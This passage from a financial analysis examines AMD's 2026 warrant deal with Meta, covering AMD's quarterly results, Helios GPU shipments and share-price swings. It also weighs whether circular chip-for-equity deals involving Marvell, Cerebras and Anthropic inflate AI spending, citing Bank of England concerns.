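Hu's claim was therefore almost certain to hold in the third quarter. AMD's non-GAAP profit included whatever it earned on the first MI450 chips but excluded the $1,097 million charge, and the warrants had added few shares, if any. GAAP profit included the charge. At AMD's non-GAAP gross margin of 56%, Meta and OpenAI would have had to buy about $2 billion of chips to generate enough gross profit to cover it. That is possible, but AMD had only begun to ship the MI450 that quarter.

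A better test is to include all of Meta's 160 million shares from the start. The deal then raises earnings per share only if it brings in enough profit to cover the new shares:

minimum extra profit = new shares × earnings per share without the deal

AMD's third-quarter non-GAAP earnings of $2.09 a share come to $8.36 a year. At that level, the deal would have to add about $1.3 billion of profit a year to offset the full dilution. At AMD's longer-term goal of $20 a share, it would have to add $3.2 billion. Arya's estimate averages $6 billion to $7 billion a year, so Hu's claim holds as long as Meta buys all 6 gigawatts and would not have bought most of the chips anyway.

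The deal looks much worse if the warrant's value counts as a cost. If Arya's total of $30 billion to $35 billion did not already allow for the rebate, subtracting the maximum grant-date value of $31.5 billion would leave between a loss of $1.5 billion and a profit of $3.5 billion over five years, before any tax savings. At the top of that range, the deal would add $0.7 billion a year, too little to offset the dilution from the new shares even at today's earnings. The actual grant-date value was lower, which helps AMD, but the revaluations also affect GAAP profit and would reduce it greatly if AMD's shares reached $600.

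## How the February predictions compare with later sales and share prices

In February 2026, AMD promised to begin shipping Meta's chips in the second half of the year and said that billions of dollars of revenue would follow. The shipments started on time. Mizuho's analysts warned that the rally in AMD's shares would fade, and it did within a week, but by October the shares had tripled. Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown suspected that AMD lacked organic demand. He was wrong about its server processors, but as of early December the evidence on its GPUs was still limited.

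### AMD's results by quarter

AMD's revenue was $10.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, the last quarter before the Meta deal. It was flat in the first quarter of 2026 and then grew faster each quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | Data centres | Data-centre growth from a year earlier | PCs and games | Embedded (industrial and other equipment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 57% | $3.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
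| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 107% | $3.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $13.4 billion | $8.5 billion | 97% | $3.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Fourth (forecast) | about $17 billion | at least $12.2 billion | not given | not given | not given |

According to Eastmoney's transcript of AMD's third-quarter call, Lisa Su expected 2026 data-centre revenue to be more than double 2025's $16.6 billion. The first three quarters brought in about $21 billion, so meeting that forecast would take at least $12.2 billion in the fourth.

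AMD's third-quarter sales and its forecast both beat analysts' estimates of $13.09 billion and $16.2 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*). If AMD reaches $17 billion, it will outsell Intel for the first time (Tom's Hardware, *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*).

AMD's cash flow was weaker than its sales. Free cash flow fell by almost two-thirds, Dina reports, and inventory reached $11.5 billion, up from $7.9 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the extra stock was for data-centre customers. Such a build-up is normal before large deliveries, but AMD could be left with unsold chips if a customer stops ordering, a risk ABI Research described.

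### Server processors and AI GPUs

Only Instinct GPUs count towards Meta's warrant, and AMD does not publish their sales separately from those of EPYC processors. Two remarks on AMD's third-quarter call allow a rough estimate of the split. Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled in a year (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD also expected revenue from data-centre AI products, mainly GPUs, to overtake revenue from server processors in the fourth quarter.

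Processors must therefore still have been the larger business in the third quarter. If processors and GPUs made up nearly all of the $8.5 billion in data-centre revenue, GPUs brought in less than $4.3 billion. Data-centre revenue grew by 97% and processor sales more than doubled, so GPU sales must have grown by less than 97%. On these figures, processors accounted for at least half of the $4.2 billion increase in data-centre revenue over the year.

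Su attributed much of the demand for processors to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent's AI model runs mostly on GPUs, but the ordinary software it operates runs on CPUs. In *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, Morgan (2026) wrote in August that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems but was benefiting from agents.

The timing also limits how much of the growth the Meta deal can explain. Data-centre revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, before AMD had shipped MI450-series GPUs in volume. Most of that revenue came from products that the deal did not cover or that AMD was already selling. The growth was also measured against a weak quarter a year earlier, when US export controls on an older GPU cost AMD $800 million in inventory and related charges.

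The new GPUs should matter more for the first time in the fourth quarter. Their sales would have to exceed $6.1 billion, up at least 40% in three months, to make up more than half of $12.2 billion. AMD expects its non-GAAP gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55% that quarter. This is consistent with the February warning from JPMorgan's Harlan Sur that price adjustments would lower margins on the Meta sales, but memory and other components had also become more expensive.

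### What reached Meta

AMD kept to its schedule. It announced on 23 July that Helios was in production (*AAI 2026*, 2026), and in the third quarter it began volume shipments of the MI455X, the GPU in the standard Helios rack. Su told analysts in November that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle all had their first racks online.

"Online" could mean very little computing power, because Meta was still testing its first Helios systems in late October. A Helios rack holds 72 GPUs (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). The Next Platform's middle estimate is 550,000 GPUs per gigawatt, and at that rate Meta would need about 7,600 racks to complete the first gigawatt. AMD has not said how many racks it has delivered.

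It is also unclear whether Meta has received the chip it ordered. AMD repeated in its first-quarter results that a custom GPU would power the first gigawatt, and in October it still said Meta "will deploy" that chip. The racks under test may contain standard MI455X chips. If so, AMD has started shipping Helios to Meta on time but has until the end of December to start shipping the custom version.

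The first gigawatt was certainly not complete by the end of September. AMD's GPU sales to all customers were less than $4.3 billion that quarter, and a gigawatt costs at least $10 billion. If the warrant is split equally across the gigawatts, a full gigawatt would have added $4.8 billion to revenue even after the largest deduction for the warrant.

AMD gave a later update on 23 November, in a filing that registers the warrant shares so that Meta and OpenAI can sell them to the public once they own them. In the filing, AMD says it does not expect either warrant to become exercisable within 60 days of 18 November, that is, before mid-January 2027. A tranche could still vest before then, because Meta has further conditions to meet between vesting and exercise, but AMD has not announced that any tranche has vested. The filing gives no date for the first gigawatt, according to Scott (2026), in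 *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*.

### The share price after March

AMD's shares ended March at $203 and tripled in about six months. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported on 7 October that they had recently passed $600, which took AMD's market value above $1 trillion.

| Date in 2026 | AMD share price | Change since 23 February |
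|---|---|---|
| 23 February, before the deal | $196.60 | |
| 24 February | $213.84 | +9% |
| 31 March | $203 | +3% |
| Early October | above $600 | more than +205% |
| 30 October | $504.80 | +157% |
| 4 November, before the market opened | about $540 | +175% |
| 20 November | about $424 | +116% |
| 23 November | $453.46 | +131% |
| 3 December | $490.43 | +149% |

By 20 November, AMD's shares had lost at least 29% since early October. Some of that loss came just before the company's third-quarter results, in a week when investors were selling AI chip shares generally. The results lifted the price by about 8% in after-hours trading, but it was more than 20% lower two and a half weeks later. The price for 20 November is calculated from Scott's report that the shares rose 6.85% on the next trading day.

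Mizuho was right that the initial excitement would fade, but an investor who sold on that advice and did not buy back would have missed a much larger rise later. Optimists in February also underestimated the shares. Morningstar's fair value of $300 was among the higher estimates, and the shares were well above it even at their November low.

Daniel Newman had predicted that no one would care about the warrant once AMD was worth more than a trillion dollars. AMD passed that value in under eight months, but people still cared about the warrant. Insider Monkey asked in a headline whether Meta would now get its 160 million shares for free.

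### Why $600 did not give Meta its shares

Meta could not have claimed any AMD shares by early October, however long the price had stayed above $600, because it also has to buy the chips. The $600 target is for the last tranche, and Meta had not yet received the full first gigawatt of chips, which it needs before it can claim any shares.

October's price might still count later, but the details of the price test are among the terms that AMD redacted. The test may require a price of at least $600 when Meta completes its purchases, or for some period around that time, in which case October's price made no difference. Alternatively, the shares may only have to reach $600 once. If October's price satisfied such a test, Meta could receive the last tranche after buying the chips and meeting the remaining conditions, even if AMD's shares had since fallen by half.

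The second version would be much worse for AMD's shareholders. Su defended the warrant by saying that shareholders would gain before Meta did, but someone who bought at $600 in October had lost 18% by 3 December. Contracts of this kind often use an average price over several weeks so that a brief peak doesn't count, and AMD's board did this for Su's share award. It would be surprising if AMD had been less careful with 160 million shares than with fewer than a million, but confirming this would require the unredacted schedule.

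### Why the shares rose

The Meta deal probably explains little of the rise. The first day's entire gain, $17.24, was 6% of the shares' rise between 23 February and 3 December. The deal may have contributed more than this if investors became more confident in it as the shipping date approached, but an event study can't measure that because too much else happened in those nine months.

Profits explain part of the rise. AMD's non-GAAP earnings were $1.53 a share in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $2.09 in the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying each by four gives a rough annual figure, which can be compared with the share price:

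before the deal: $196.60 ÷ $6.12 = 32 times earnings

3 December: $490.43 ÷ $8.36 = 59 times earnings

Earnings per share rose by 37%, while the price that investors paid for each dollar of earnings rose by 83%. Most of the increase was therefore a bet on profits that AMD had not yet made. (Under GAAP the shares look dearer still. Scott puts them at 94 times the past year's earnings in late November.)

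AMD gave investors reasons for the bet by forecasting that revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that server-processor revenue would double. Ninety days earlier, it had forecast server growth of more than 70%. Nvidia's limited supply also helped AMD, because customers who could not get enough Nvidia GPUs had to look elsewhere. But by November AMD too was short of supply, so it could not take every order that Nvidia was unable to fill.

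General enthusiasm for AI shares must also have contributed, and the selling in the week before AMD's results shows how far its price could move with the rest of the sector. But investors did not treat all chip companies alike, and Intel's shares had their steepest fall in decades after it published its fourth-quarter forecast. Demand for processors is the explanation best supported by AMD's results, because the processor sales had already happened and Meta gets no reward for them under its warrant.

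### Whether the demand was organic

Britzman's suspicion was clearly wrong for processors. For GPUs, the five customers AMD named on its November call are a poor test, because some big buyers get more from AMD than chips. OpenAI and Meta have AMD warrants. Anthropic, whose terms differ from Meta's, agreed in July to deploy up to 2 gigawatts, and AMD has committed to invest in Anthropic, according to Colliander.

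AMD's November filing covers warrant shares only for OpenAI and Meta, so Microsoft and Oracle seem to have bought Helios racks without receiving AMD stock in return. Their purchases are the best evidence so far of ordinary demand for the new GPUs, but that evidence is weaker because both companies also rent computing power to AI developers. If OpenAI's warrant, like Meta's, counts purchases that third parties make for it, OpenAI could be earning shares from some of the racks at Microsoft or Oracle.

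After the third-quarter results, Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters he thought the incentives had played a role in some of the sales, but that a pent-up need for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. O'Donnell, whose comments Colliander quotes in Swedish, did not estimate how much each contributed.

O'Donnell is probably right about why customers wanted a second supplier, but his reason explains only why Meta would buy some of AMD's GPUs. The warrant was meant to influence how many it bought. A company that needs an alternative to Nvidia might be content with 1 or 2 gigawatts and use the possibility of buying more to get better prices from both suppliers. O'Donnell's view also applies only to GPUs, which were the smaller part of AMD's data-centre sales when he gave it.

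AMD's supply shortage makes the warrant harder to judge in hindsight. If AMD can sell every GPU it makes in 2027, another customer might have paid full price for each one that Meta gets at a discount. But the sales figures also fit the possibility that those other customers came to AMD because OpenAI and Meta had already committed to it, and that AMD would have reserved less manufacturing capacity without OpenAI's and Meta's orders.

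### The other five gigawatts

The largest prediction of February, that Meta would buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, is almost entirely untested. AMD and its customers plan to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027 across all customers. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together have agreements for up to 14 gigawatts. If AMD meets its 2027 plan and 2026 adds only a little, about 11 gigawatts would remain for the three years after 2027, or nearly 4 a year.

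On the November call, an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the money and land for even the first 3. She replied that AMD was planning the data centres jointly with them and that "we know where the GPUs are going". Her answer makes it less likely that Meta would order chips just to earn shares and leave the chips in a warehouse, although Su has an obvious interest in saying this.

AMD's forecasts also imply a rough price per gigawatt. Revenue for 2026 should be about $52 billion, so growth of 80% would bring it to $94 billion in 2027, and AMD expects more than 80% of that, or about $75 billion, to come from data centres. If processors make up about half of data-centre revenue in 2026 and processor revenue then doubles, it would reach about $33 billion. The remaining $42 billion, spread over 3 gigawatts, is $14 billion per gigawatt. Six gigawatts at that price would cost $84 billion,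 between the $60 billion Reuters reported and The Next Platform's $115.5 billion. The calculation assumes that AMD ships the chips in the year customers install them. It also uses revenue after any deduction for the warrants, so the invoiced price could be higher.

Meta's next order will be hard to interpret. Assuming the warrant is split equally across the gigawatts, the shares for each gigawatt were worth $13.1 billion on 3 December, nearly the whole $14 billion. If AMD's share price has met the target for the second tranche, Meta would have good reason to order a second gigawatt even if the first had disappointed.

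## Whether such deals inflate the AI economy

If Meta orders a second gigawatt partly to collect AMD shares, and investors take the order as proof of demand, the market for AI chips will look healthier than it is. Soon after the deal, journalists extended this worry to the whole industry. Rose Velazquez, writing for Built In on 24 February 2026, described the deal as one of a series in which billions in AI investments change hands "in a closed loop". In *How to understand the circular dealmaking fueling the AI boom*, published by Fast Company Middle East on 3 March, Chris Morris asked whether such deals were strategic or "a way to inflate AI's growth".

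Morris called the question of whether such deals inflate the AI economy complicated. He thought AMD gained credibility and its customers a reliable supply of chips. But Jacob Bourne, an analyst at EMARKETER, told him that the deals were "not a validation of organic demand for AI", because they blur the line between revenue from customers and investment by partners. EMARKETER's note on the Meta deal had treated it as ordinary procurement.

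The criticism grew over the summer. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), published on 5 August, described large AI companies investing in smaller ones that then buy their products, and warned of a domino effect if an AI bubble burst. A blog of the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc (2026) went furthest, calling almost all of the tech companies' AI profits "fake" because hyperscalers record gains on their stakes in private AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exchange payments with them in a closed loop.

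These critics claim that the deals lead companies to buy more chips than they otherwise would, and that the deals push share prices and profits above what the businesses justify. The two claims need different evidence, because the second could be true even if the deals didn't increase total chip orders.

### Other suppliers' deals

In AMD's agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chipmaker would receive equity in its customer, the reverse of the Meta deal. AMD (2026) announced on 22 July that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD had committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic at a future date. AMD will also use Claude widely in its engineering, so each company buys from the other.

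AMD's forecasts for 2027 imply a price of $14 billion per gigawatt, so 2 gigawatts would cost $28 billion, and AMD's investment could pay for 18% of that. The announcement did not make the investment depend on Anthropic's purchases. But because AMD is supplying cash, this deal is closer to Nvidia's investment in OpenAI than to AMD's arrangement with Meta. It should also add more to AMD's reported revenue than the Meta deal. If AMD pays a fair price for Anthropic's shares, it can report the full price of the chips, without a deduction like the one for Meta's warrant.

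Cerebras, an American AI chip maker, has given OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, according to Colliander. The warrants may have helped Cerebras win the commitment, but if all of it is binding, a later rise in Cerebras's share price would not give OpenAI a reason to order more.

Marvell, which designs chips for other companies, published much fuller terms for its deal with Google. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 19 August describes a warrant that lets Google buy 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. About 1.4 million of them vest during the first year whether or not Google buys anything from Marvell. The rest vest in 240 equal tranches, one for each $500 million that Google spends on custom chips by early 2033, so Google would have to spend $120 billion to earn them all. SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* values the shares at $12.2 billion,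 but Google would pay the same amount for them, so it profits only if Marvell's share price rises above $206.58.

Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* worked out the rebate. Each tranche contains about 240,000 shares. At $230, roughly Marvell's price after the announcement, the calculation is:

240,042 × ($230 − $206.58) = $5.6 million, or 1.1% of $500 million

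At Marvell's June high of $329.88, the rebate would be 5.9%. These figures somewhat understate the warrant's value, because Google can wait until August 2033 for a higher price. With an exercise price of one cent, as in AMD's warrants, the rebate would have been 11% at a Marvell share price of $230. For Meta, the corresponding figure is 30%, based on AMD's closing price on 24 February and The Next Platform's estimate of the chips' cost.

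| Supplier and customer | Orders | What the supplier provides | Who gets shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and OpenAI | Up to 6 gigawatts | Warrant for 160 million shares at one cent | OpenAI, in AMD |
| AMD and Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts | Warrant for 160 million shares at one cent | Meta, in AMD |
| Cerebras and OpenAI | $20 billion commitment | Warrants | OpenAI, in Cerebras |
| Marvell and Google | $120 billion to earn every share | Warrant for 59 million shares at $206.58 | Google, in Marvell |
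| AMD and Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | Investment of up to $5 billion | AMD, in Anthropic |

### From one order to the next

An equity-for-orders deal feeds on itself only if the announcement raises the supplier's share price, which makes the customer's promised shares more valuable. The customer must then order more chips because of that gain, and investors must treat the new order as independent demand and push the price up again.

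Share prices tend to jump when such deals are announced. AMD's did after both of its warrant deals, and Marvell's rose 9.8% when it disclosed its deal with Google. A large order is good news even at a discount, so the jumps don't show that investors were fooled. The gains may not last, and AMD's shares lost most of their February gain within days.

On 24 February, the 160 million AMD shares promised to Meta under its warrant gained $2.8 billion in value. The 160 million promised to OpenAI under its own warrant gained the same amount, although OpenAI had ordered nothing new. In late November, Scott valued each company's promised shares at $72.6 billion, about $14 billion less than they were worth at AMD's early-November price of $540.

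Whether the gain leads to more orders is much less certain. AMD offered Meta a large discount from the start, and that discount may well have attracted the order. But a discount is not a loop. A loop needs the rise in AMD's share price from one order to help bring about the next. A rough upper estimate comes from assuming that Meta spends its whole gain on more AMD chips and that each new order lifts AMD's shares in the same proportion as the original one. The orders then form a shrinking series, which adds up to:

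total orders = original order ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the customer's gain from the rise in the share price, divided by the value of the order that caused it. For the Meta deal, using the low estimate of $60 billion for the chips:

r = $2.8 billion ÷ $60 billion = 0.046

total orders = $60 billion ÷ (1 − 0.046) = $63 billion

Judged only by first-day share price reactions, the loop is weak. It would add $3 billion, or about 5%, for the Meta deal. AMD's shares rose more on the OpenAI deal, so r was about 0.10 and the same calculation gives $7 billion. Using the higher estimate of the chips' cost, $115.5 billion, roughly halves both percentages.

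The result depends heavily on how much of AMD's later rise the orders caused. By 3 December, the shares covered by Meta's warrant had gained $47 billion in value since the day before the deal. If the deal had caused all of that gain, r would be 0.78 and total orders would reach about $277 billion, more than four times the original amount. The deal probably caused only a small part of it, but the loop could be much stronger in a boom, when investors bid up the share price sharply after each new order.

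The circular financing had not completed one cycle by early December, when AMD and Meta had still not announced a binding order for a second gigawatt.

Investors knew about the warrant from the start, but the headline totals were easier to misread. Futurum compares the $120 billion in Google's deal with Marvell's earlier $75 billion estimate of its custom-chip pipeline, and calls the difference a "quantum leap". Google would have to spend the $120 billion to earn the whole warrant, but it has not agreed to spend that much, and Marvell's filing describes the purchases that earn the shares as "discretionary". The same is true of the value of Meta's last five gigawatts, which Meta has not agreed to spend.

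### What the $660 billion counts

In early 2026, reports often put Big Tech's AI spending for the year between $630 billion and $700 billion. The figure of roughly $660 billion is the sum of four companies' capital expenditure forecasts, assuming each spends the most it planned. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the forecasts for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, using Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft in the first column. The table's totals for early 2026 are sums of his figures.

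| Company | Forecast in early 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Total | $630–660 billion | $720–740 billion |

The low end matches the "at least $630 billion" that Reuters calculated on the day of the Meta deal. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) gives a figure near the upper end for the same four companies. Invezz's *Inside Big Tech’s $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026) adds the software and cloud company Oracle, which takes the total above $700 billion. That same week, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the four companies had lost more than $660 billion in market value since announcing their results and plans.

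The forecasts cover each company's total capital expenditure, including spending unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, named robotics and satellites alongside AI when it announced its $200 billion. Still, Fortune (2026) described the spending as more concentrated than before on expanding computing power for AI. Much of that goes on buildings and power equipment, which last far longer than chips and could have other uses.

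The four companies' spending plans grew during the year. Sharon Goldman (2026) put their first-quarter spending at more than $130 billion, and Fitzgerald put their third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion. The third-quarter figure was 84% higher than a year earlier and brought the nine-month total to over $515 billion. To meet their October forecasts, the four would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter. Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the year's total would be nearly three times that of two years before.

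*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a still higher figure, up to $828 billion, but for five companies. Investors no longer automatically welcomed such figures. Quiroz-Gutierrez links the fear of overspending to a $1 trillion fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms.

### How much of the spending depends on suppliers

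Meta's AMD purchases are a small part of this total. They would average $12 billion to $23 billion a year, depending on the estimate of the deal's value. That is 1.6% to 3.2% of $730 billion, the midpoint of the October forecasts. If only three-quarters of the $730 billion is for AI, the upper figure rises to 4.2%.

Even these percentages are too high for 2026, because shipments had barely begun. In the third quarter AMD sold less than $4.3 billion of GPUs to all its customers, about 2% of what the four hyperscalers spent. The warrant's effect on total spending must be even smaller, since without it Meta would probably have bought many of the same chips, or Nvidia's.

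A broader estimate includes the other help that suppliers give the four companies. The table models a year in which Meta earns a fifth of its AMD shares and Google spends about $18.5 billion, the average yearly amount needed to earn its whole Marvell warrant. The low column values Meta's shares at AMD's share price before the deal and uses Futurum's 1.1% rebate for Google. The high column uses AMD's share price on 3 December and the 5.9% rebate. Both columns include the maximum that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom indicated they might invest in Meta's October share sale.

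| Help from suppliers in one year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of Meta stock | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| AMD shares earned by Meta | $6.3 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Google's gain on Marvell shares | $0.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total | $11.5 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Share of $730 billion | 1.6% | 3.0% |

The table leaves out undisclosed deals and ordinary price cuts, and it counts a discount as if it were money. But the omissions would have to be very large for suppliers to be the hyperscalers' main source of funds.

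Lenders matter far more than suppliers. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If the four companies had issued all of those bonds and spent the proceeds on capital expenditure, the bonds would have paid for about 42% of the $730 billion. After subtracting the suppliers' $5 billion, the companies would still have needed roughly $420 billion, or 58%, from their operations, savings and other sources. The four companies can't account for all of the bonds, because the Bank also counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

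The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors expected to provide about half, mostly as debt. This outside funding differs from circular financing because an investor such as a pension fund that buys Meta bonds does not also sell Meta chips.

AI developers such as OpenAI depend much more on the companies they buy from. OpenAI raised $110 billion in a February 2026 funding round. Morris reported that $50 billion came from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, so two companies that sell computing power or hardware supplied 73% of the total. If OpenAI spends Amazon's money on Amazon's cloud services, Amazon can report the payments as cloud revenue and cite them as a reason to build more data centres. Some of the hyperscalers' spending that looks independent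 of any supplier may therefore rest on demand that the hyperscalers themselves funded.

Guarantees could increase this dependence further. DW cites reports that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project, more than Nvidia's entire revenue in its last financial year. A guarantee costs the supplier nothing as long as the customer pays its debts, so it isn't counted as money invested. But lenders might refuse to finance the project without Nvidia's guarantee, in which case the whole amount would depend on it.

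IEEE ComSoc's argument is strongest for these developers, but even there, "fake" is the wrong word for most of the profits. A hyperscaler that marks up its stake in OpenAI reports a gain it has not received in cash, and investors should discount that gain. But Meta's advertising income is cash from outside the AI industry, as is the money that businesses and consumers pay for AI services.

### How losses could spread

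Suppliers and customers that own stakes in each other can lose money together even if every order is genuine. AMD's shares fell from about $540 on 4 November to about $424 on 20 November, which cut the value of the shares promised to Meta and OpenAI by more than $18 billion each. Neither company owned those shares yet, but a customer counting on them to pay for chips would have had that much less to spend.

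AMD, in turn, is exposed to its customers through its $1 billion investment in Meta and the $5 billion it has committed to Anthropic. Losing all $6 billion would equal about two and a half times its third-quarter GAAP profit, but less than 1% of its market value. It would lose far more if Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic cut their orders.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee wrote that AI investment had supported global growth but that its financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The committee thought the rapid growth of this financing was tying the global financial system more closely together, making stress in one part more likely to spread to another. High interest rates, government debt and conflict in the Middle East added to the risk of several things going wrong at once.

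The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments total slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and promises of backup funding as well as existing debt. The companies will meet many of these commitments from normal income, and the total is not a forecast of losses. It is hard to find out who would lose money if the companies could not meet them, because a single company may finance a data-centre project, supply its equipment and buy its services, often through a separate legal entity that keeps the debt off the company's balance sheet.

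AMD's deal with Meta fits only part of this description. It is circular because the customer gets shares in its supplier, and opaque because the vesting schedule is redacted. But the warrant involves no borrowing. Meta's binding commitment is for one gigawatt, worth $10 billion to $19 billion, which would make up less than half a percent of the $4 trillion. The Anthropic deal adds a cash investment in a private company. A guarantee as large as the one reported for OpenAI would matter much more to the Bank's argument than either deal.

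Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week before the Bank published its report, though their shares then partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The Bank found that the damage to other markets was limited and that the UK financial system remained resilient. But it warned that in a more severe fall, investors with losses on shares might also have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

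### Users, scarce chips and ordinary rebates

The best reply to the inflation argument is that people and businesses are paying for AI. After Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported their results in October, Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, concluded that demand for AI was "hot", although she called the spending "monstrous". Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, also said that the company needed AMD's chips to meet customer demand. Bourne may have been right in March that the deals did not validate organic demand, but by October there was better evidence of demand.

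Revenue from AI does not prove that the spending will pay off. Customers may be happy with services that cost more to provide than they bring in, and an AI developer that sells below cost can grow rapidly for as long as investors cover its losses. Cloud revenue is stronger evidence when it comes from a bank or a retailer than when it comes from a developer the cloud company has invested in.

Chips were also scarce. AMD could not meet all of its demand in November, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. While factories are full, a warrant can do little to increase the supply of AI chips. It mostly determines which customer gets them and whose chips that customer buys. The risk comes later, if manufacturers expand their factories to meet orders that customers placed partly to get the shares.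 Scarcity alone can also exaggerate demand, because buyers who fear a shortage may order early. Bourne thought the companies behind these deals were stockpiling chips.

In *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, published in October 2025, UBS argued that circular deals were significant in scale but "not overwhelming". It estimated that Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI could provide up to 13% of Nvidia's 2026 revenue, or about $35 billion. Nvidia later replaced that arrangement with a smaller investment, but 13% is a sizable share of sales for the industry's largest company, and the estimate covers only one customer.

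Defenders can also point out that large buyers commonly get rebates, and that Meta was not the first to receive one in shares. A December 2025 filing carried by FinancialReports shows that Marvell gave Amazon a warrant for 1,045,171 shares, which vest as Amazon buys Marvell's optical links for connecting chips. At $230 a share, the warrant would be worth only about $240 million even if Amazon paid nothing for the shares. This example and Google's rebate of 1% to 6% support the view that a warrant can work much like a volume discount. The comparison helps AMD much less, because the shares it promised Meta could return most of what the chips cost.
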